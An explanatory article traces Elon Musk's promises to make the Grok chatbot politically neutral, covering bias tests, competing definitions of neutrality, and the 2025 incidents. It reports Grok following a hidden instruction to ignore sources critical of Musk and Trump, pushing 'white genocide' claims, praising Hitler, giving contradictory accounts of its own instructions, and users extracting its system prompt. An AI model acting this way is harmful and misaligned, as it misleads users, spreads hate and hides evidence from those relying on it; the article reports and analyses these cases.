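# Elon Musk's promises to make Grok politically neutral, 2023 to 2026

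## The December 2023 promise and what "neutral" could mean

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in March 2023. xAI has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026 and is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence. Grok runs on a large language model, a program that learns how words are used together from vast amounts of text. People can use it through its own apps or on X, Musk's social network. On 8 December 2023, the day xAI opened Grok to paying X subscribers, Musk promised to move it "closer to politically neutral". He has since repeated the promise in several other forms, both before and after a series of scandals in 2025 that included posts by Grok praising Hitler.

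Musk's political aim predates Grok. In April 2023 he told the television host Tucker Carlson that he would build "TruthGPT", a "maximum truth-seeking AI", and complained that OpenAI was training ChatGPT to be politically correct. OpenAI had already rejected that description. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's anti-woke chatbot "Grok" is too woke for its audience*, it wrote in February 2023 that the people who review ChatGPT's answers should favour no political group, and that any bias was a bug.

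Grok's first customers expected an anti-"woke" chatbot, and many felt cheated. Oremus collected their complaints in *Elon Musk promised an anti-‘woke’ chatbot. It’s not going as planned*, which the Washington Post published two weeks after the launch. One user asked whether trans women are real women, and Grok answered "yes". An anti-vaccine influencer asked why vaccines cause autism, and Grok answered that they do not. Others found it endorsing diversity programmes, and its answers on climate change were also progressive. When the Post tested Grok, it still gave the answers shown in the users' screenshots. Jordan Peterson, the conservative psychologist, found Grok nearly as woke as ChatGPT. Musk replied that the Internet, on which Grok was trained, was "overrun with woke nonsense", and that Grok would get better.

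### Rozado's test and Musk's reply

Musk made the pledge in reply to a chart of Grok's results on the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of more than 60 items. The test places a person on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from authoritarian to libertarian. David Rozado, a researcher at Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand, had given Grok the test. Business Insider's *Elon Musk vows to change his AI chatbot* (2023) reports that the chart placed both Grok and ChatGPT on the left-libertarian side, with Grok further left. Rozado told Oremus that the similarity was not very surprising, since both models had probably learned from similar Internet text.

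*The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) describes how to give political questionnaires to chatbots, as part of a larger study of 24 models, including Grok, on 11 tests. A script sends the model one item at a time, each in a new conversation, along with the permitted answers and a randomly chosen phrase that asks it to pick one. Chatbots often reply with a paragraph, so a second model matches the reply to a permitted answer. In a sample of 119 replies, these matches agreed with Rozado's own reading 93% of the time. If the chatbot declines to choose, the script repeats the question, up to ten times. The test's usual scoring then turns the answers into a political position, and Rozado averaged ten runs per test.

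Musk wrote that the chart "exaggerates the situation", but added that "we are taking immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral." In a second post he said that some of the questionnaire's questions were "outright ridiculous" and that many lacked nuance. One of his examples was the statement that first-generation immigrants can never fully integrate in their new country. Rozado agreed that the chart put Grok further left than some of his other tests had, but Marginal Revolution's *What is the political orientation of GROK?* (2023) quotes his view that it was "clear" that Grok's answers often fell left of centre.

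Musk's complaint about nuance has some independent support. In August 2023 Willison (2023) reported on a similar dispute over ChatGPT, in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had found that models were far more likely to answer without bias when a question was open-ended than when they had to choose a degree of agreement. This may be why WIRED's account of Grok differed from Rozado's chart. Writing there on 14 December, Knight (2023) found the chatbot carefully neutral on several divisive issues, and also reported Rozado's observation that asking Grok to explain its thinking could nudge it toward the centre. Rozado accepts that forced choice is a real limitation, but argues that his results are not just noise, because scores barely moved between runs and nearly all the tests agreed, except the Nolan Test, on which most models scored as moderates. His results are compatible with Knight's,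 since a chatbot can hedge in open-ended answers and still lean left when it has to pick an option.

Musk described the change as "immediate" but gave no date or measure for it, and he did not name a test he would accept in place of the Political Compass. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, contacted Rozado with questions about method within minutes of the chart's appearance. But when the Post asked what the company was doing to alter Grok's politics, neither Musk nor X replied.

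Tests published in 2024 still put Grok on the left. Mowshowitz (2024), in *How Chatbots became Political*, a New York Times essay on Rozado's larger study, reports that Grok's "fun mode" was classed as a "Democratic Mainstay", more liberal than the median model. This is weak evidence of a broken promise, because Rozado ran those tests in December 2023 and January 2024, when xAI had had at most two months to change anything. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, combined four measures: how a model answered three questionnaires, how closely its wording resembled that of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, which way its policy recommendations leaned, and how positively it wrote about 290 public figures. Grok Beta, a later model, ranked second least biased of 20 chatbots, with a moderate tilt to the left. The ranking cannot show how far Grok had moved, because the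 first Grok was never tested on the same four measures.

### Four ways to change a chatbot's politics

A company that wants to shift a chatbot's politics can change the text it learns from, how people rate its answers, its standing instructions, or the pages it looks up while answering.

Musk has mostly blamed the left lean on the text that models are trained on. In a post quoted by Social Media Today, he complained of a "vast mountain" of left-wing material online and a much smaller right-wing one, because "the right doesn't write very much". Changing the text is a slow fix, since it has no effect until the company trains a model on it, and xAI said even the first Grok took two months of training. It is also imprecise, because nobody can predict exactly which opinions a given set of texts will produce. Musk's explanation is also unproven. Rozado tested five "base" models, which have learned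 from raw text and had no further tuning, and they scored close to the centre. But their answers were so incoherent that the scores looked much like those of random guessing, so he leaves open whether the usual left lean comes from the text or from later tuning.

The next stage is fine-tuning, in which a company teaches the raw model to behave like an assistant. As Mowshowitz explains, much of this consists of people rating possible answers thumbs up or thumbs down, and each rating passes on a little of the rater's sense of what is acceptable. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* reports that researchers trace part of the left lean to this stage, because it rewards answers that seem "kind and fair". Fine-tuning is cheap and much quicker than training a new model. Using example texts instead of ratings, Rozado turned an OpenAI model into a "RightWingGPT"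 with about 32,000 snippets from sources such as *National Review*, and into a "LeftWingGPT" with a similar number from the other side, for about $2,000 in all. Both then scored as he intended. Changing a model's stance on single issues is harder, because a preference it learns on a few topics can spread to many others.

Changing the system prompt is faster still. The model reads these standing instructions, written in plain language, before the user's message. Adding a sentence to them can alter its behaviour quickly without a full update, as Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Fortune (2025), but that sentence applies to every subject at once. The New York Times gave an ideology survey to successive versions of Grok in 2025, after a series of xAI updates that included new instructions. According to FlowingData's summary, *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences*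 (2025), more than half of the answers had moved right by 11 July, while about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved left.

Search results can change Grok's answer from one minute to the next without any action by xAI. Grok draws on recent X posts, and xAI can choose which sources Grok consults but not what people write there. In April 2024 many verified X users spread a false story that Iran had attacked Israel, and Grok wrote it up as a news headline. Search also complicates testing, because a researcher who tests a model through its API, the connection for developers, usually bypasses the consumer app's instructions and may bypass its searches. Such tests mainly measure the effects of training text and tuning.

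### Three meanings of "neutral"

Musk made his pledge in response to a chart with a centre, so the most natural reading is that Grok should move toward the middle. On whether abortion should be legal, a middle answer might be that it should be legal early in pregnancy and restricted later. That is still a position, and people who would allow abortion in nearly all cases have as much reason to reject it as people who would forbid it. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, makes this point more generally, saying that a political moderate's positions are positions too and that neutral writing takes none. A score in the middle is also ambiguous because, as Rozado notes, a model can get one with moderate views throughout or with strong views on both sides that cancel out.

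Sanger's alternative is to present every main view sympathetically, with its best arguments. On abortion, the chatbot would give the arguments for and against legality without taking a side. American broadcasters worked under a similar rule, the Fairness Doctrine, from 1949 until the 1980s. Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture* records complaints that giving both sides airtime can create a false equivalence with fringe views and that many stations avoided controversial subjects. Someone also has to decide which views count as main ones and how much space each deserves, and equal space is not always fair.

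A third definition leaves those decisions to the people who disagree. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) calls it "maximum equal approval." The best answer is the one that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage approving on both sides. Stray rejected the idea that a neutral AI should never change anyone's mind. Such an AI would have to hide good arguments and important facts whenever they might persuade someone.

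In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) expressed the definition mathematically and tested it with 7,434 Americans on 20 disputed policies. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be an answer's average approval on each side, from 0 to 1. The first step discards any answer that another answer beats on one side without doing worse on the other. From those that remain (the "Pareto frontier"), the second step picks the answer with the smallest gap, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|. The first step matters because an answer that both sides dislike equally also has no gap. Grok's answers had almost no gap, but the first step discarded them on 19 of the 20 issues.

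For abortion, the researchers sorted participants by whether they thought it should be legal or illegal in all or most cases, then had them rate answers without telling them which model had written each one. Some answers argued for one side, while others gave each side a paragraph of equal length and ended with the trade-offs. Across all 20 issues, conservative answers scored 0.74 with conservatives and 0.48 with liberals, and liberal answers scored almost the reverse. Balanced answers scored 0.68 and 0.69, and came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the issues. An answer that is neutral in the second sense is therefore often neutral in the third sense too. Abortion was one of the harder cases, with conservatives' approval 26% lower for balanced answers than for answers on their own side. Stray and colleagues attribute such large drops to people who object to the other side being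 included at all.

### Neutral, truth-seeking, "based"

All three definitions suit questions of value better than questions of fact, where neutrality can conflict with the truth-seeking Musk had promised earlier. By Musk's reasoning the two goals did not conflict, because he had equated training an AI to be "woke" with training it to lie, so removing the wokeness would make a chatbot both more truthful and more neutral. That reasoning fails on the question about vaccines and autism. Grok truthfully answered that vaccines do not cause autism. An answer halfway between the camps would have been false, and one that gave each camp a respectful paragraph would have been misleading.

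Musk also sold Grok as edgy and unfiltered, a third standard alongside neutrality and truth-seeking. This is close to what its fans mean by "based", internet slang that praises someone for saying what they think no matter whom it offends. Those fans would consider a blunt no the based answer to whether trans women are real women, while a neutral answer would lay out the disagreement. Truth-seeking gives less guidance here, because much of the dispute is over what the word "woman" should mean.

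In *The Road to MechaHitler*, the economist Paul Krugman argues from the left that truth and neutrality conflict in much of American politics. He writes that chatbots usually summarise informed opinion on climate and economic policy fairly well, and that Republicans call the result left-wing because their party has taken positions against it. A conservative would dispute how much of that expert opinion is itself partisan, but wherever the evidence favours one party, an accurate answer will look slanted to the other. For this reason, Stray and colleagues asked about values, such as support for a carbon tax, and not about whether the climate is changing. They expect that equal approval would favour factual answers because people dislike misleading arguments, but they have not tested this.

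Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that full neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, because what counts as neutral is subjective and because bias enters through the training data, the algorithms and the users. They still think developers can approximate it, and they draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree. Musk's promise fits that view, since by saying "closer to" he promised only a change of degree. Checking that change would require knowing which kind of neutrality he meant and where Grok had started, and he had disputed the one chart that offered a starting point.

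## Two system prompt changes that xAI blamed on employees

Twice in the first half of 2025, users found Grok following instructions that seemed to suit Musk. Both times, xAI said someone had changed the system prompt without permission. The first case came less than a week after Musk launched the Grok 3 model on 17 February as a "maximally truth-seeking AI".

### February 2025: sources to ignore

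Grok 3 embarrassed Musk almost immediately. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that the model called him the biggest purveyor of misinformation and listed Trump first when users asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty. xAI acknowledged the death penalty answer and patched it by adding a system prompt line that had Grok reply that an AI is not allowed to make that choice.

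On 23 February, an X user known as Wyatt Walls posted another line from the prompt: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." Walls wrote in the post, which Latin Times (2025) reproduces, that the line was in the part of the prompt "that returns search results". The line therefore instructed Grok to disregard one kind of evidence among the pages and posts it found, but did not forbid it to criticise Musk. Anyone who saw only Grok's answer could not tell that sources were missing.

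Some users found the instruction by asking Grok, including one who, according to eWeek, asked it to "print out all instructions" it followed when deciding who spreads the most disinformation on X. Others found it by switching on the "Think" setting, which shows the reasoning the model writes before its answer. TechCrunch reproduced the behaviour once, as it reported in *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions of Trump* (2025), but by Sunday morning Grok was naming Trump again.

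The line did not work well even while it was in force. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Grok Briefly Censored Criticism of Musk and Trump* (2025) quotes Business Insider's finding that Grok still called Musk a "notable contender" for the title, although its visible reasoning included the instruction to ignore such sources. This is probably because an instruction about search results does not change what the model learned in training.

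Babuschkin, who ran xAI's engineering, confirmed that the line was real. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes his explanation that an employee had pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He said the employee had come from OpenAI, had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and "saw the negative posts on X and thought it would help". He added that "Elon was not involved at any point" and that xAI reverted the change as soon as users pointed it out. He took the episode as a sign that the system was working, since users could catch the mistake only because xAI did not protect its prompts.

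Although xAI did not protect the prompt, it contained an instruction never to display it, which Babuschkin explained as a way to stop Grok from reciting the prompt unasked. He also said that code reviewers had missed the change. If so, the change passed a review, and the failure was the company's as well as one employee's. VentureBeat quotes a former xAI engineer, Benjamin De Kraker, who asked whether people could really change Grok's system prompt without review.

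Grok's answers on the subject changed again after xAI removed the line. In April The Decoder asked Grok 2 and Grok 3 the misinformation question, and both replied that the largest source was hard to identify, even when the reporter rephrased it. xAI said the prompt had not changed, so The Decoder suspected fine-tuning or some other adjustment that outsiders cannot see (*xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*, 2025). Nobody has confirmed this. The softening was also incomplete, since in May AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025) quoted a recent answer in which Grok wrote that the evidence "leans toward Musk".

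### May 2025: "white genocide" under unrelated posts

On 14 May, a user asked @grok, the account that posts Grok's replies on X, how many times HBO had changed its name. Grok answered that it had changed twice since 2020, then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, the claim that white farmers there are the victims of a campaign of racial killing. Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'*, give the reply in full. Grok wrote that some people call the genocide real, citing farm attacks and the anti-apartheid song "Kill the Boer", while courts and experts attribute the attacks to general crime. It said it remained "skeptical of both narratives". For several hours, the bot also raised the subject in replies to posts about baseball, video games and cuts to Medicaid. Many of the replies later disappeared from X.

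Not all of the replies endorsed the genocide claim. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) quotes one, under a question about a baseball pitcher's pay, which noted that a South African ruling had called the genocide narrative "imagined". *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (Axios, 2025) quotes another, under a landscape photo, which stated that "distrust in mainstream denials of targeted violence is warranted". Several replies presented both sides as if this were a question of values, but the evidence weighed against the claim. The court had rejected it in February, and police data suggest that farm attacks affect all racial groups and that theft is the usual motive.

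Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had repeatedly claimed on X that politicians there were promoting the genocide of white people. On Monday 12 May the Trump administration, which had halted refugee arrivals from other parts of the world, welcomed white South Africans as refugees, 59 of them by The Independent's count. The next day Musk shared a post with a video of a South African road lined with white crosses and wrote "So many crosses". The post claimed that each cross stood for a murdered white farmer. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* recounts that when users asked Grok whether this was true, it answered that the crosses commemorate farmers of any race. The off-topic replies began a day later.

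xAI gave its explanation late on Thursday 15 May. At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on the 14th, it wrote, someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt, which directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". This broke xAI's internal policies, and whoever did it had circumvented the code review that prompt changes are supposed to go through.

Outside experts had already pointed to the prompt. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that two computer scientists told 404 Media that someone who wanted to change a bot's output very quickly, with no regard for side effects, would edit its system prompt. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got the standard reply about white farmers. In an Associated Press report carried by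 Newsday (2025), she said that chatbot output normally varies, but these replies kept making nearly identical points. She concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response and mistakenly made it appear far more often than intended. It is less certain when the replies began. Axios mentions screenshots of similar replies from the preceding few days, which would not fit xAI's timeline, but could not immediately verify them.

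### The remedies and the published prompts

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review every change and comment on it. It would add checks to ensure that employees could not modify the prompt without review. And it would set up a monitoring team, working around the clock, to deal with bad answers that its automated systems had missed.

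xAI started publishing the prompts at once, the only one of these measures that outsiders can easily check. The prompt for the @grok bot contained the sentences "You are extremely skeptical" and "You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media," followed by "You stick strongly to only your core beliefs of truth-seeking and neutrality." Other instructions were to treat search results as a first pass, not as Grok's own beliefs, and to express uncertainty when unsure.

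Musk's promise had thus become a written instruction, but the instruction did not define neutrality, leaving the model to interpret it. The sentence about mainstream authority is also hard to reconcile with neutrality, because it singles out mainstream sources for suspicion without a similar warning about fringe ones. This favors whoever is challenging the accepted view.

Renée DiResta, who writes about online propaganda, thought publishing the prompts could be good or could be "transparency theater that ends quickly if it embarrasses Elon". She also wanted companies to disclose when they had adjusted a model's behaviour by hand after training, which a published prompt does not reveal. Babuschkin replied "Good point" to a similar request. Willison (2026) points out that xAI was updating the published prompts manually and that they never included some of the wording xAI blamed for Grok's posts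 in July 2025. The published prompts have still been useful to researchers and reporters. The New York Times used old ones to recreate earlier versions of Grok for its ideology survey, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

### The Holocaust answers and Grok's accounts of itself

On 15 May a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had killed. Grok replied that "mainstream sources" put the number at around six million, but that it was "skeptical of these figures without primary evidence" because numbers "can be manipulated for political narratives". It added that the scale of the tragedy was "undeniable". Primary evidence is plentiful and includes the Nazis' own records. The US State Department's definition of Holocaust denial covers gross minimisation of the number of victims, as TechCrunch noted in *Grok says it's 'skeptical' about Holocaust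 death toll, then blames 'programming error'* (2025).

It is unclear whether this answer came from the same change to the prompt. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, from the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that xAI attributed the answer to the unauthorised modification. The Decoder reported that xAI had not clarified whether the two were connected, and the attributions quoted in the press came from Grok itself. The published prompt's instructions to be extremely sceptical and not to defer to mainstream authority might well lead a chatbot to cast doubt on a figure it associates with "mainstream sources", even without tampering. In that case the fault would lie in wording that xAI had approved. By 21 May Grok was answering questions about the Holocaust from mainstream academic sources.

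Grok also offered explanations of the "white genocide" replies, telling Fortune that its creators at xAI had "explicitly directed" it to accept the genocide as real. It gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci the purported text of the instruction. In a version quoted in The Batch, Grok was to include this perspective "even if the query is unrelated", which would explain the HBO reply.

A language model asked why it behaved oddly can produce a plausible confession whether or not it is true, so the neat fit is no reason to believe Grok's explanation. Grok can also search X, where people were speculating about what xAI had done. Its explanations were inconsistent too. When CNBC asked whether xAI had programmed it to promote "white genocide", Grok denied it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Futurism (2025) collected two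 later posts about the Holocaust answer. In one, Grok called the answer "nuanced, not skeptical", and in the other it blamed a "programming error" that had made it question the death toll.

Grok's reports of its own instructions can sometimes be right, because the model receives its system prompt as text and can copy it out. The line that users extracted in February was genuine, but this is known only because Babuschkin confirmed it. xAI never confirmed the text that circulated in May or disclosed what the modified prompt had contained. The alleged text told Grok to accept the genocide as real, which fits poorly with some of its replies, which kept citing a court that called it imagined. The text could still be genuine, because Grok may have followed a real instruction badly. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok,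 started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts".

### How far xAI's explanations can be trusted

xAI explained the February change much more fully than the May one. In February, a named executive confirmed the wording, gave a motive and denied that Musk was involved. In May, an unsigned company post explained when and how the prompt was changed, but did not give the wording or a motive, or mention Musk. Musk had not commented when Platformer published its account. xAI named no employee in either case, and Gizmodo noted that in May the company did not plainly state that an employee was responsible. The closest it came was promising to stop "xAI employees" from changing the prompt without review.

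The February wording and the May replies are well documented, and there is strong evidence that someone changed the prompt in May. The only evidence that the people responsible acted without orders is xAI's own account.

Critics suspected Musk because he had a motive both times. Grok's answers had described him as a spreader of misinformation before the February change, and had contradicted a post he shared the day before the May one. Gizmodo noted that in 2023 Musk had X's engineers alter its algorithm after a Super Bowl post by President Biden drew more views than his own. It added that 3:15 AM in California was early afternoon in Qatar, where Musk was about to land. This answers the objection that he would have been asleep, but it isn't evidence that he did anything. Gizmodo conceded that it had no proof, and that staff may have decided to change Grok in Musk's favour after seeing it correct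 him.

The best evidence for xAI's version is how soon Grok went back to contradicting Musk. *Elon Musk's Grok 3 Was Told to Ignore Sources*, by Al-Sibai, reports that the February instruction was gone and Grok was again naming Musk among the most significant spreaders of disinformation. On 15 May Grok told Fortune that the genocide claim was "widely debunked" and named Musk as someone who amplified it. A company with a settled policy of protecting its owner would be unlikely to have allowed this. But a hasty order from above, withdrawn once it became embarrassing, would look much the same from outside. The investor Paul Graham compared the crude May replies to the bugs that follow "a recently applied patch", which suggests that someone was in a hurry but doesn't show whether it was an employee or management.

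An employee trying to please Musk without being asked would explain both episodes, and Babuschkin described something close to this in February. This explanation is hardly more reassuring about the promise of neutrality than a secret order from Musk, because it would mean that Grok could drift toward his interests without any instruction from him, and that xAI's review process had failed to stop this twice in three months.

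## The "politically incorrect" update and the MechaHitler posts of July 2025

In June 2025 Grok told a user on X that right-wing violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. NPR points out that Grok was right, and that the pattern goes back to at least 2001. Musk was therefore asking Grok to change a factual answer, and making that answer more balanced would have made it less accurate.

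Musk also said xAI would use Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding what was missing and deleting errors, and would then train Grok on the result. On 21 June he asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" to use in training. The replies Czopek collected included claims that second-hand smoke is not real and that Covid vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths.

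On Friday 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference. Users noticed one, but Grok's answers did not all lean the same way politically. The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* (2025) reports that on Saturday Grok said cuts to the weather services by Trump and Musk had contributed to deaths in that weekend's Texas floods. When a user in another thread asked whether a particular group was putting subversive themes into Hollywood films, Grok said yes and named Jewish executives. It also told a user that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental", citing the conservative Heritage Foundation.

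xAI changed the published prompt only after these replies. The Verge puts the change at 7:01 PM Eastern time on Sunday 6 July. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) gives Monday, citing Lucas Hansen of CivAI. Sunday has better support, because The Verge gives the time to the minute and Business Today's *Elon Musk's Grok gets updated to become a 'politically incorrect' chatbot* (2025) also reports Sunday evening.

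Under the new lines, Grok was to look for "diverse sources representing all parties" when answering questions about current events, which is close to neutrality in the sense of presenting every main view. It was also to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", and it could make politically incorrect claims as long as it could substantiate them. In May the prompt had only contained a warning against deferring blindly to the media. The new lines included no instruction to assume that posts on X were biased.

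### The posts of 8 July

On 8 July, a troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg called children who had died in the Texas floods "future fascists". Grok singled out the surname and added "every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme about Jewish names. When a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with "this problem", Grok answered "Adolf Hitler, no question", and in a later reply it recommended camps. It also began calling itself MechaHitler, after a character in the video game *Wolfenstein*, and wrote violent sexual fantasies about a real user.

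xAI disabled the bot at about 3:13 PM Pacific time. It deleted many of the posts and, according to NPR, removed the "politically incorrect" line from the prompt the same day. Linda Yaccarino resigned as chief executive of X the next morning without giving a reason.

Foreign governments reacted quickly, partly because Grok had insulted their leaders. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler* reports that Turkey banned Grok over posts about President Erdoğan, the country's first ban on an AI tool, although Reuters described the block as partial. Poland reported xAI to the European Commission over Grok's remarks about politicians, including Prime Minister Donald Tusk. In the United States, lawmakers told xAI in the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) that the posts revealed "clear and significant gaps" in how it developed and reviewed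 its models before release. The Anti-Defamation League, which had defended Musk earlier in the year, called the update "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic".

### Musk's explanation and xAI's

On 9 July, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". He later blamed "a system prompt regression" that had let people manipulate it. By his account, users were the main cause of the posts, and xAI's fault was making Grok too obliging.

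xAI apologised late on 11 July, in a statement usually dated 12 July, and gave a more technical account. A Dutch website, *groks instructies*, preserves the text. At about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code "upstream" of the @grok bot, meaning code that runs before the model receives its input, had added a block of old instructions to the prompt. The update stayed live for 16 hours. xAI wrote that the fault was independent of the underlying language model and that no other service using Grok was affected.

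To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see whether the behaviour stops. These pointed to three of the old instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. xAI wrote that together these instructions led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce any leanings in a thread, including hate speech.

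This account is more plausible than Musk's. It gives a mechanism, and its times are consistent, since 16 hours after 11 PM is 3 PM the next day, when xAI shut the bot down. It also explains why only the public bot went wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *No, Grok, No* on 9 July that, by all reports, the problem had not affected the Grok that people used privately. A fault in the model itself should have appeared in both, unless they were running different models.

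The account is harder to reconcile with what happened before 7 July. Grok wrote its replies about Jewish executives during the holiday weekend, at least a day before the faulty update and before the new lines appeared in the published prompt. Either xAI was using the new lines before it published them, or something else had already changed. Mowshowitz suspected the sources Grok was retrieving, because at least one user had noticed the bot's politics shift while the public prompt stayed the same.

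The published prompt could not show what caused the posts, because it did not contain the wording that xAI blamed. But the revived block contained the lines on scepticism, truth-seeking and neutrality that xAI had published in May, so Grok was under instructions to be neutral when it praised Hitler.

xAI did not list the "politically incorrect" line of 6 July among the causes, although it had removed that line on the day of the posts. Mowshowitz doubted that the line was enough by itself, and was confident that adding it to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would have produced nothing similar. Wyatt Walls, the X user who had exposed the February instruction, pointed to a larger change two days before the posts, which removed lines telling Grok to be cautious about X posts and search results. That would fit xAI's picture of a bot that echoed what it read, but it would make the cause a deliberate edit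 and not only an accident in old code.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that in some cases Grok made Nazi references without prompting. This is a serious problem for Musk's explanation that Grok was too compliant with requests, since apparently nobody had requested these references. The Hitler answer fits his explanation fairly well because it came in response to a leading question. The remark about the surname fits less well because, in NPR's account, Grok raised the name itself and users then asked what it meant. However, Mowshowitz notes that messages to Grok could contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot of any of these exchanges may not show everything the bot was responding to.

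xAI's version copes better with unprovoked posts, because an instruction to offend people can work without a user's help. But none of the revived lines mentions Jews. The antisemitism had to come from elsewhere, whether from the thread, the search results or the model's training. Read, in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up*, argues that a prompt edit is generally not enough to change a chatbot's whole personality, and thinks new training data probably contributed. Others suspected that Grok had learned from the "divisive facts" Musk collected in June. Mowshowitz raised the possibility of "emergent misalignment", in which a model that learns to behave badly in one narrow area, such as writing insecure code, starts behaving badly in general. He guessed that training had played some part. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute gave the prompt more weight, telling Czopek that "a single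 sentence can fundamentally change" how these systems respond.

These views are compatible if the revived instructions triggered tendencies the model already had. xAI's account would then be accurate but incomplete, because it doesn't explain why a request to be blunt and engaging led to posts about Hitler. In the Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to tell like it is* (2025), the Stanford law professor Nate Persily said that tricking a chatbot into saying terrible things matters less unless it indicates how the model normally performs. He added that it is hard to tell how Grok normally performs.

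### Whether the May safeguards worked

The safeguards that xAI had promised in May did not stop the update. One was a review of changes to the prompt, but these instructions arrived through a change to other code, and xAI did not say whether anyone had reviewed that change. The company also wrote that before a release it usually tests the model alone and then the whole bot, including how the prompt performs with different kinds of X users. These tests either did not cover the update or missed the problem.

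Monitoring worked somewhat better. xAI wrote that it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating at once, but it did not disable the bot until after 3 PM, at least three hours later. Publishing the prompts helped reporters find the "politically incorrect" line within a day, but nobody outside the company could have spotted the revived block.

xAI deleted that block and then tested the bot on simulations of the threads that had set it off. It also promised further monitoring and more checks before release. Unlike in February and May, it did not blame an employee.

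### Why Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions

Musk launched a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July, the day after the posts, and again described the aim as "maximally truth-seeking". Within two days users had found that it often looked up his opinions before answering. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes a test by the programmer Simon Willison, who asked Grok for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict. The model's visible reasoning showed it searching X for "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)". Other users saw similar searches when they asked about abortion and immigration, and AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed the behaviour with a question about colonising Mars. Grok did not search for Musk's views when asked about the best type of mango.

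Nobody found an instruction telling Grok to look up Musk's views. Willison guessed that Grok knew xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, so it checked what Musk thought when someone asked for its opinion. Grok's response to a differently worded question supports this guess. When a user asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok consulted a range of sources and set out the arguments on both sides. Read adds that the prompt told Grok to represent all "stakeholders", and that Grok seemed in its reasoning to take this word as a reference to Musk.

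xAI largely confirmed the guess. On 15 July, in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, it explained that the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". The same statement dealt with a leftover from the previous week. Grok has no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web, found the jokes about MechaHitler, and gave that as its name.

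The company fixed both problems by changing the prompt. Under the new wording, Grok's answers "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. For questions about itself, Grok was to trust its own knowledge and avoid searching. Two days earlier, the company had conceded in a comment in the prompt that copying its developers' views was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and had promised to fix the underlying model. That promise mattered more than the prompt change, because a model can keep a habit that its prompt forbids. Telling Grok to rely on its own values also makes its training more important.

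*Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of how to detect ideological bias in chatbots, reproduces another Grok 4 instruction from these weeks, which bears directly on Musk's 2023 pledge. If a political question forces a format or a partisan response, Grok may ignore those restrictions and pursue "a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". Taken literally, this would let Grok refuse the forced choices of the Political Compass Test, the kind of question Musk had objected to at the start. It would also have applied to Willison's demand for a one-word answer.

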